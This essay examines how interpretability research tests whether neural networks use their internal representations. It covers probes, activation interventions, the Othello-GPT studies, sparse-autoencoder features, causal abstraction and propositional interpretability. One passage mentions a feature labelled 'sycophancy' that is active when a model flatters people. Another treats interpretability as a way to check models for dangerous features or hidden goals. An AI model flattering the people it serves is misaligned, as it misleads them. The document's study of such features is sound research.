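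It is harder to say what a successful probe shows about the network. *Probing Classifiers*, a 2021 survey of the method, observes that researchers have drawn different conclusions from good results, including conclusions about the quality of the hidden states, the readability of the information in them, and how easily it can be extracted. None of these conclusions is about whether the network uses the information.

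A powerful probe might compute the information itself instead of reading it from the hidden state. If a hidden state stored only the words of a sentence, a large enough probe could learn to parse the sentence from them, even if the network never did. Researchers therefore prefer small probes, and compare their results with those of probes trained on a network with random weights. Yetman likens this to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, you probably can too, but you might not be able to follow clues that a clever friend can. A child might also miss clues that you could follow, so a small probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is missing.

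Another problem is that a probe may detect a different property that correlates with the intended one. Yetman describes an experiment in which Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using the hidden states of the language model LLaMA. The probes' accuracy ranged from about 72% to 97%. When the researchers negated the statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably learned something that correlated with truth in the original statements.

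Even a probe that decoded the right property perfectly would show only that the network's internal state carries information about that property and, on Yetman's view, that the information is exploitable. The probe is a separate model, so training it doesn't show what the network's later layers do with that state.

### Removing, adding and swapping

To test for use, researchers intervene. They run the network on an input, stop at some layer, change the hidden state, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with what it would have been. Many of these experiments assume that a property corresponds to a *direction* in the hidden state, meaning a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the units. Let u be such a direction, scaled to length one. The amount of u in a hidden state h is then h·u, which one gets by multiplying the two lists of numbers unit by unit and adding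 up the results. There are three basic interventions:

removing: h′ = h − (h·u)u

adding: h′ = h + αu

swapping: h′ = h + (h_source·u − h·u)u

For example, take a state with two units, h = (5, 0), and the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). The amount of u in h is 3. Removing it gives (3.2, −2.4), which contains none of u. Adding −6 times u instead gives (1.4, −4.8), where the amount is −3, so a linear probe that reads u would give the opposite label. For a swap, researchers run the network on another input and record its state, h_source. If the amount of u in h_source is 7, they raise the amount in h from 3 to 7 and leave the rest of h unchanged. They can also replace the entire state with h_source.

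Yanai Elazar and colleagues developed the first of these into a method called *amnesic probing*, posted in 2020 and published in 2021. They removed the directions from which linear probes could read a property, then looked at how the model's predictions changed. Removing anything from a hidden state may do some damage, so, as Harding describes, they also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions and compared the results. If the random removal does as much damage, the original result is no evidence that the network was using the property.

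Harding also recommends a control to test whether an intervention on one property disrupts the model's information about others. One set of units can carry information about several properties, so an intervention on a noun's number might also scramble information about the sentence's grammar. Researchers can train probes for the other properties and check that the probes' predictions stay roughly the same after the intervention. They can't do this for every property, but probes take little compute to train, so they can check many.

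### The Othello board

The best-known experiments of this kind use the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the current board isn't obvious from the list of moves.

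Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network of the kind used in language models on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of moves such as "A4, H6", and its task was to predict a legal next move. The training data didn't include the rules or a description of the board. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this. A second network, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of 0.02% on the full range of games, even though a quarter of all possible games had been removed from its training.

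They then trained probes to say whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of the squares at every layer, while probes with one hidden layer were wrong about 1.7% at the seventh layer. Probes of this second kind trained on a network with random weights were wrong about at least a quarter of the squares, so the probes weren't working out the board by themselves.

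Next, the researchers changed single discs. If the probe read a square as white, they adjusted the hidden state x a little at a time until the probe read it as black:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

This is the formula for training a network, except that it changes the hidden state instead of the weights. L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want, and α sets the size of the step. Changing one layer often wasn't enough, because the network keeps a hidden state for each move in the game and later layers draw on all of them. The unaltered states could therefore restore the original disc. In one example, the network undid the change in the next layer. The researchers therefore repeated the change at each later layer.

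If the network uses the information, its predictions should now be the legal moves for the altered board. On 1,000 test positions, the researchers counted how many moves the network wrongly included or left out. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with the 2.68 expected if the change had made no difference. On 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the average was even lower.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, revised one of these conclusions. Li and colleagues had thought that the network stored the board in a form that linear probes couldn't read. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and the probes got up to 99.6% of squares right. Linear probes for black and white had failed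 because a disc's colour depends on the exclusive-or of whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, which no weighted sum of the two can compute.

The new probes also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into the player's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the hidden state at each layer. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction. They found another direction for discs that had just changed colour.

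| Intervention | Average errors if it had no effect | Average errors observed |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
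| Subtract the "just changed colour" direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The evidence that the network encodes discs as "mine" and "yours", rather than black and white, was mainly that a much simpler probe could read them that way. The interventions alone could not have shown this. In any one position, turning a white disc black is the same as changing its owner, so both kinds of edit should lead to the same new moves, and both worked.

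The network seems to have at least two ways of finding legal moves and to use both, although later papers often describe only one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), for instance, describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes got the whole board right with the earliest at which the legal moves were right. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes came first, and this happened more often as the game went on. Late in the game most of the empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to find them without the whole board. But changing the board state inside the network still changed its predictions in late positions, with an average of only 0.11 errors, so it seems to use the board there too.

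### A board that the network ignores

None of this shows that the network uses the board at every layer where a probe can find it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, tested each layer separately. They took a position with two possible next moves, ran the network on the board produced by one move, and changed its hidden state at a single layer to match the board produced by the other. They then checked whether its predictions became more like those for the second board, averaging the results over 50 games.

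In an eight-layer network, the intervention worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers it did nothing, even though linear probes were more accurate there than almost anywhere else:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares the probe reads correctly | 90.8% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

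Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the information about the board is complete by the middle layers and that the network has already used it before the last layers. On this account, the information remains in the last layers but is no longer used there.

They also trained smaller networks. One with a single layer predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the larger network. But changing the board encoded in it did not properly change its predictions. A network with four layers behaved much like the one with eight. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also reports that shallow networks contain the board but do not use it.

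A plausible reason for this is that checking whether a move is legal takes further computation, because several squares must hold the right discs in combination. In a one-layer network, the layer's output goes almost directly to the scores for each move, so no later layer can do the checking. The network presumably gets most moves right in some cruder way.

This is the clearest case of the difference between Harding's first two conditions. The hidden states in the one-layer network and in the last layers of the large one carry much information about the board, but they don't represent it by the use criterion. A researcher who had only run probes would have concluded that the last layers represented the board best.

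### Bridges and state capitals

Nobody can list every fact that a language model might carry, so researchers often start from the hidden states and look for patterns. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks each hidden state into a few patterns, called *features*, from a very large set. One feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet was active when the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in any of several languages, and when the input was a picture of the bridge.

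Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three properties that Templeton's group tested. The feature is *sensitive* to the bridge if it becomes active when the bridge comes up. It is *specific* if it reaches its highest values only then, which rules out that it stands for bridges or landmarks in general. It is *causally efficacious* if changing it changes the output. When Anthropic raised the feature's value far above normal, the model brought up the bridge in almost any conversation. For example, it named the bridge when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. Raising a feature for brain sciences made the model name neuroscience instead of physics as the most interesting science.

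These results are weaker evidence of use than the Othello results. They show that turning up the feature makes the model talk about the bridge, but not what the feature does at its ordinary strength when somebody asks about San Francisco.

Anthropic's 2025 work on tracing circuits comes closer to showing this. The researchers graphed how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another as the model produces an answer. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the work, describes the graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, but according to the graph, the model first gets from Dallas to Texas, then combines Texas with a feature for naming a capital to get Austin.

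To check a graph, the researchers replaced the values for one feature with those for another. In a simpler case, they gave the model the prompt "the opposite of small is" and replaced the values for "antonym" with the values for "synonym". The model answered "little" instead of "large". In the Dallas case, they replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

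After the intervention, the later layers used the new state to produce its capital, which is the change that Harding's "expected way" calls for. If the intervention had merely damaged the model, we would expect nonsense, or perhaps another city in Texas. The result also shows that the later layers can do more than pass on a stored association between Dallas and Austin. But it comes from an intervention on one prompt, and the model might reach other capitals differently.

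### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention can fail to change the output even when the network uses the information. If a network stores a fact in two places, changing one of them may leave the output as it was. The self-correcting Othello network shows that this is a realistic possibility. Yetman compares it to a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike, either of which would have been enough. Unlike the house fire, the network can be rerun, so researchers can change both places. An intervention can also fail because it changes what the probe reads without changing what the later layers read. Harding therefore wants an intervention to change what every plausible probe for the property reads, and suggests approximating this by training several probes.

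False positives are more worrying. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions often produce hidden states that the network never enters by itself. Suppose the natural states for some category fill a circle of radius 1 around zero, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They applied three common intervention methods to real networks, and in each case the altered states differed from the natural ones by more than natural states differ from each other. They also cite 2025 experiments by Jack Lindsey and colleagues that multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

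Leaving the natural range can be harmless, as it is for the unused unit h₃ in the exclusive-or network. But an unnatural state can also set off parts of a network that are normally silent. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that adds up three units and answers "A" if the total is above zero:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

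Inputs of type A produce the hidden state (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates u₁, or (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates u₂. Inputs of type B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate nothing. No natural input activates u₃.

To find the difference between A and B, a researcher might now subtract the average B state from the average A state, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the B state (0, 0, 1, 0) produces (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The total rises from 0 to 0.5 and the network answers "A". But u₁ and u₂ are still at zero, and the whole effect comes from u₃. The researcher has learned that adding the difference between the averages can flip the answer, but nothing about how the network normally recognises an A.

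The same intervention can also cause a change that shows up only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add another layer, a context signal and a third possible answer, "C". With the altered state, the network answers "A" when the context signal is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above that. In any natural state, it wouldn't answer "C" until the signal passed 1.25. Tests that used only signals below 0.75 would miss this difference.

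A swap can change the output even when the network doesn't use the information being swapped, a problem Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described in 2023. Suppose a hidden state has two components, (a, b). The first, a, is 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, but no later layer uses it. The second, b, is always 0, but the output would change if it weren't. By the swapping formula, a swap along the diagonal direction u = (0.71, 0.71) from a singular sentence with state (1, 0) into a plural one with state (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The output changes because b is now 1, even though the network ignores a, the only component that carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. The change could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the network uses the information about number that lies along the diagonal.

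These problems affect some of the experiments above less than others, because the more specific a predicted change is, the less likely it is to happen by accident. A stray pathway could easily make a model talk about a bridge, but it is much less likely to produce the correct legal moves for 1,000 impossible Othello boards, or the capital of whichever state the researchers put in.

Researchers have started to build checks into their software. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a library for studying reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during fine-tuning. The library records a component's natural states a over a set of inputs and calculates their average μ and their covariances Σ, which describe how the units vary together. It then measures how far an altered state lies from the average:

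D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

For a single unit, D is the number of standard deviations from the unit's average. If a unit averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, setting it to 3 gives D = 4. By default, the library flags any state with D above 2. It labels a flagged state "harmless" if the intervention's effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in score, and "pernicious" otherwise.

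This warning is useful but crude. With many units, even natural states lie far from the average by this measure. For 512 units, a typical natural state would have a D of about 23, so a threshold of 2 makes sense only if one rescales the distance. Sorting by the size of the effect also misses dormant changes, which have no effect in the contexts the researcher tried. And a large effect from an unusual state might still come from the pathway the network normally uses, as in the Othello experiments.

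Grant and colleagues tried to prevent the problem instead. While searching for the directions to swap, they added a penalty for altered states that differed from the average natural state with the same properties. In a small artificial task, the penalty reduced the distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 without making the interventions less accurate. They warn that the penalty reduces but does not eliminate the risk of activating a hidden pathway.

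### Looking for a state that is wrong

Testing Harding's third condition requires a different experiment, which starts with a mistake the model makes. Suppose the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it treats "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher trains probes for parts of speech, changes the hidden state until these probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, and checks that probes for other properties still give the same readings. If BERT now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word. If not, the mistake came from somewhere else.

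Mutual information allows for such errors because it is an average over many inputs. A state can carry plenty of information about a word's part of speech and still be wrong about "waltzes". For Dretske, by contrast, a state carries the information that something is so only if it *is* so. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that this would rule out misrepresentation if a state represented only what it carried information about.

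Harding's example is imaginary. The Othello studies come closest to a real test, but they create an error instead of finding one the network made by itself. Li and colleagues took a network whose hidden state matched the board and changed that state so that it was wrong about one disc. The network then predicted moves that fit the false board rather than the actual game. This shows that a false state would lead to the corresponding mistakes, so error is possible in the sense Harding requires.

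A test of whether a network misrepresents the board by itself would have to start from the network's own illegal moves. Only about one in 10,000 predictions is illegal for the network trained on random games, but Li and colleagues also trained one on championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. Probes also read the board less accurately from this network, with an error rate of 9.4% at the best layer. The network may often have the board wrong, or it may carry the board in a form the probes can't read as well. Harding's procedure could distinguish these possibilities. When the network predicts an illegal move, a researcher could check whether a probe finds a disc in the wrong place, correct that disc in the hidden state, and run the remaining layers again. If the prediction becomes legal, the network had misrepresented the board, and if it stays illegal, the error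 probably arose in computing the legal moves.

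## What evidence of use explains about a network, and what it leaves open

If correcting a disc in the Othello network's hidden state fixes an illegal move, this shows that the later layers use the state's information about that square. It is less clear whether it also shows what the state means, whether the network believes anything about the board, or whether calling the state a "representation" explains anything that the network's equations don't.

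### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues sort scientists' notions of representation into three levels. At the first level, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be useful for the system's goals, or in a format that the rest of the system could use. At the third, the system must actually use the state. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels, because they think each suits different questions.

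The first level suits questions about what information a system keeps and what it loses. But at that level much of vision seems pointless, because processing can't add information about the input. The signals leaving the retina already carry all the information about which object is in view that later stages could extract from them. At the second level, the purpose of the later stages is to put the information into a form that the rest of the brain can use easily. Neuroscientists often test for this with a linear probe, assuming that a brain area can extract whatever a weighted sum can.

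A successful probe supports what Baker and colleagues call a "how possibly" explanation. It shows, for example, how a person *could* recognise faces from activity in the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. Explaining how people actually recognise faces requires evidence of use. Here, that evidence is that electrical stimulation of the area makes people see face-like things, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

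The second and third levels need separate tests, as the Othello experiments show. Linear probes read the board almost perfectly from the last layers, but changing the encoded board there had no effect. Looking only for evidence of use can also miss information that could become useful later. Someone who has memorised the sound of a foreign phrase without knowing its meaning has a stored pattern that does almost nothing yet but will help them learn the language. Similarly, an engineer who plans to retrain a network for a new task mainly needs to know whether it contains the right information in a usable form, even if it doesn't currently use that information.

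### Matching a network to an algorithm

Changing one state at a time doesn't show how a network's states work together. Researchers use *causal abstraction* to test a hypothesis about the whole computation. They write down a simple algorithm that the network might implement, pair each variable with a part of the network, and check whether changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable.

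Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in one respect. The answer is yes if both pairs contain matching objects or if neither does. A natural algorithm has three steps:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

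B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

Here the A's are the four objects and C is the answer, with 1 for yes. Geiger and colleagues also give a small network that does the task. Its first hidden layer, for inputs of 0 or 1, is

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)

h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If x₃ and x₄ match, h₃ and h₄ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two units is 1 and the other is 0. So h₃ and h₄ together correspond to B₂, which is 1 when x₃ and x₄ match. The later layers use all these values to output 0 for yes and a positive number for no.

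Now take the input (1, 1, 1, 0), where only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. Replace h₃ and h₄ with the values they have when the last two inputs are both 0. In the algorithm, this corresponds to setting B₂ to 1, which changes the answer to yes. The network's answer changes to yes as well. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree in this way for every permitted change i:

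τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

L is the network and H is the algorithm. Run(L, i) gives all the network's values after the change i, τ translates those values into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm. In practice, researchers try many swaps and report how often the final answers agree.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of units. In an earlier study, Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on this task and couldn't match the algorithm's variables to separate groups of units. They succeeded after rotating the hidden layer, which means describing it by directions instead of single units.

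Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a system carries out an algorithm if and only if there is a match of this kind, after a suitable translation. On this view, the claim that a child or a network compares the two pairs separately is a testable claim about causes. The state corresponding to B₂ also meets Harding's three conditions for representing a property: it carries information about whether the second pair matches, the network uses that information, and the state can be wrong. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except that one mismatched pair puts it into the state it normally enters for matching pairs. We can explain its wrong answer by saying that it misrepresented the pair as matching.

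Geiger and colleagues point out a difficulty with this explanation. A second algorithm, in which B₂ is also 1 for that one mismatched pair, fits the network perfectly. If the network follows the second algorithm, its hidden state was correct. This is the disjunction problem again, with "matching, or this odd pair" in place of "horse, or cow at night". The interventions alone favour the second algorithm, so to say that the network made an error, we have to prefer the first despite its slightly worse fit. That can be justified, for example if the first algorithm is simpler and predicts more, or if the larger system treats the answer as a mistake and corrects it.

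### When every algorithm matches

A more general problem is that a match may be too easy to find. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any translation they like, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
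2. No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
3. At every layer, some hidden state would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units, in the right order, to fit the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Most of these are plausible for a large language model. Roughly, the result holds because each hidden state belongs to only one input, so a complicated enough translation can identify the input and compute the value any algorithm's variable would have. After a swap, the translation can select a hidden state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The translation is then computing the algorithm itself. As with the pairings in Shea's music class, a match is easy to get if the mapping can be defined to fit.

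The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They trained a small network on the task with the two pairs. When they allowed only rotations as translations, the match was good in the early layers and much worse in the third, which suggested that the variables were easiest to find in the early layers. With a flexible non-linear translation, that difference disappeared, and the match was nearly perfect in every layer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) makes the related point that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in a network each variable is.

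They also tried untrained networks with random weights on the same task, and the most flexible translation reached over 80% agreement with the algorithm. They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Only the larger models learned this task in training, but with a non-linear translation the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size. These models don't even meet the fifth assumption. Perfect agreement therefore can't show that a model has learned an algorithm unless we also know how much the translation contributed.

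One answer is to allow only rotations and other linear translations. When Sutter and colleagues did this with the largest Pythia model they tested, agreement rose as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training, as it should in a good test. But the restriction is hard to justify in general, because some networks encode information non-linearly. Róbert Csordás and colleagues, for example, trained small networks to repeat sequences and found that a symbol's identity determined the *direction* of a pattern in the hidden state, while its place in the sequence determined the pattern's *size*. Researchers may miss such variables if they allow only linear translations, but they will find whatever they look for if they allow everything. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to choose a point in between.

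Linear translations can also mislead. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, they sometimes agreed with the algorithm more often than the model got the task right, so the translation may have learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear translations can also connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable the researchers were looking for. In one test, a rotation combined with a further linear step made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends safeguards, such as changing several variables at once, but says they reduce the problem without eliminating it.

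A better restriction, I would argue on the evidence so far, comes from testing the translation on new cases.

 

Sutter and colleagues found that a translation failed when they tested it on people's names that weren't in its training data. Geiger and colleagues centre their reply on this failure. They accept that even a contrived match shows that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, but deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour. A child who succeeds with shapes and faces by following the three-step algorithm should also succeed with arrows pointing up or down. The same reasoning applies to language models. Jing Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that locating an algorithm's variables with linear translations helped predict how a model would do on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two others when the prices are in Turkish lira.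 A translation that had only memorised its training cases would not help make such predictions.

### What a used state means

Even a match that holds up on new cases doesn't fully determine the content of a state. In Geiger and colleagues' example, B₂ can mean "these two faces have the same expression" only because they assume that A₃ and A₄ stand for faces. If the same network receives arrows, B₂ means that the arrows point the same way. We can use causal abstraction to work out what the states in the middle mean once we know what the inputs and outputs mean. The inputs to a language model are pieces of text, so we can't use this method to settle whether the model's states are about Poland or about sentences that mention Poland.

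Experiments on frogs have the same limit. Baker and colleagues describe studies in which frogs tried to catch cardboard cutouts that had only a worm's general shape and movement. This suggests that the frog uses only features that the cardboard and the worm share, but it doesn't settle the old dispute over what the frog's signal means.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, says that theories of content usually rely on the information a state carries, how the system uses the state, or both. Information works well for perception, where a state that responds to edges plausibly represents edges. It works less well for addition or democracy, which a system can't detect the way it detects edges. Use works better for abstract ideas but often leaves several interpretations open. Few people now think either is enough alone.

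Evidence of use leaves open whether a used state must have a meaning that people can name. According to the *strong feature hypothesis*, a network's whole computation breaks down into directions in its hidden states, each standing for something a person could understand on its own. If so, a large enough catalogue of these directions would describe the network completely, and researchers could check it for dangerous features. The weaker claim that networks encode some things people can name as directions has good support, including from the Othello board and the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

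The evidence for the strong version is much weaker. Chalmers notes that just under half of the 34 million units in Anthropic's largest sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. Only a little over half of London's boroughs had their own unit. Supporters can reasonably reply that a larger autoencoder would fill many of these gaps.

A larger catalogue wouldn't help with states whose function is purely internal. A program that repeats a step five times has to keep count, and the count affects what it does next, but it needn't correspond to anything in the input or output. If a network kept such a count, a researcher might find nothing in common among the texts that activated it most strongly. The count would meet the use criterion, but only someone who already understood the procedure could make sense of its role.

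Some of what a network "knows" may also not be in any particular state. Dennett called this kind of representation tacit. Suppose a chess program searches through millions of possible continuations and chooses a move because of how they turned out. It may have no state that represents the reason for the move. If there is no such state, an experimenter can't change it to test whether the program uses it. This example doesn't show that language models work the same way, and training somewhat favors making a fact easy to read if several later layers need it. But if a catalogue of a network's representations has no entry for a goal, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't pursue the goal.

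A label can be misleading even when it seems to fit. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside a model and for the thing in the world that the pattern is about, which confuses vehicle with content. Chalmers gives the example of a feature that Anthropic's researchers labelled "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters people. People can flatter others without thinking about flattery. So the feature might represent flattery, or it might just be part of what makes the model flatter. We would expect turning it up to produce more flattery in either case.

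### Belief, acceptance and intention

Chalmers thinks that knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough, especially for AI safety. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or have one as a goal. Chalmers therefore proposes *propositional interpretability*, which aims to find a system's attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs, goals and probabilities. Ideally, it would produce a "thought log". In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

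Present methods are far from changing a network's answers as consistently as a new belief would change a person's. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a middle layer of the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which looks like the effect of a changed belief. But a copy of the model edited with the same method still didn't name the Eiffel Tower when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called". A person who believed the tower was in Rome could normally give the travel advice and complete the prompt.

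An experiment showing that a network uses a state leaves open whether the network believes anything in the ordinary sense. Chalmers sets aside the objection that an AI system has no mind and so can't believe anything by defining *generalised* attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. Baker and colleagues agree that a system could have representations at all three of their levels without having a mind, beliefs or understanding.

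Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that looking inside a network can't show whether it believes something or only *accepts* it, meaning treats it as true for practical purposes. A lawyer might accept that a client is innocent during a trial without believing it. Both states guide what the lawyer says in court, and both have to fit with the lawyer's other assumptions. But a belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across situations, whereas an acceptance varies with what is at stake. A probe that detects "true" in a hidden state would give the same result for either. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start from how a model behaves across many kinds of conversation, with different prompts, tools and earlier messages.

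Friedman and Duede are right that one experiment in one setting can't distinguish belief from acceptance, but their argument counts more against narrow testing than against studying internal states. Researchers could vary the evidence and the stakes separately, and check each time whether the same hidden state changes and whether later layers still use it. That would be better evidence than behaviour alone, since a model could say the same thing in two conversations for different reasons. Williams and colleagues also reject a sharp contrast between behavioural and internal methods, because researchers can't find out what an internal part does without looking at its effect on behaviour. Friedman and Duede allow that internal methods have a place, though not the largest one.

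### Chemero's challenge when every equation is known

Chemero doubted that calling the angle of a governor's arms a representation added anything to van Gelder's equations. Explaining a trained network by its representations is even harder to justify, because anyone who has the weights has every equation and can calculate the output for any input.

A defender of Chemero can also use causal abstraction. A contrived match reflects the translation rather than the network, and if the match is genuine, the algorithm is just a smaller set of equations. We can predict the result of every swap from the facts that B₂ is 1 when h₃ equals h₄ and that C depends on B₁ and B₂, without saying that B₂ is *about* anything. Van Gelder's equations for the governor likewise leave out the atoms in the metal without introducing representations. On this account, researchers who study the insides of networks are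 discovering simpler dynamics, and content is at most what Egan calls a gloss.

The best opposing argument starts from how much longer a language model's equations are than the governor's. Two equations and a few constants describe the governor, so its dynamical explanation was already short. A language model's equations contain billions of constants, and someone who has them all can run the model but usually can't tell from them what it will do. Chalmers lists three faults in an explanation that stops there: people can't follow it, it predicts what the system does without explaining why, and it misses generalisations. He grants that the lower-level account will often predict more accurately, and doesn't claim that explanations using representations are always better.

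A representational description of the Othello network can be much shorter than a list of its activations. Each of the 64 squares is empty, black or white, so describing the whole board takes 64 × log₂ 3, or about 101 bits. The network's hidden state for a single move is a list of 512 numbers, which takes 16,384 bits at 32 bits each. The board description, together with the rules of Othello, is enough to predict quite accurately which moves the network will favour after a researcher changes a disc. It can also apply to a second network with completely different weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) builds this idea into its definition by treating representations as compressed versions of a network's causal structure that make networks easier to compare.

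Saying what the states are about lets us use what we know about the world to predict what the network will do. Someone who knows that the 64 variables stand for squares on a board can look up the rules in a book, without studying the network. Chemero's defender can reply that the compression comes from having 64 variables, which we could call s₁ to s₆₄ without mentioning a board. That is true, but we would then have to discover how changes in these variables affect the output and write down a long list of rules. In the governor's case, saying what the states were about brought no similar gain, because van Gelder's equations already included the engine's speed.

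This advantage depends on how well the description fits the network. A prediction based on the board and the rules is wrong whenever the Othello network predicts an illegal move, whereas running the network's equations always gives its actual output.
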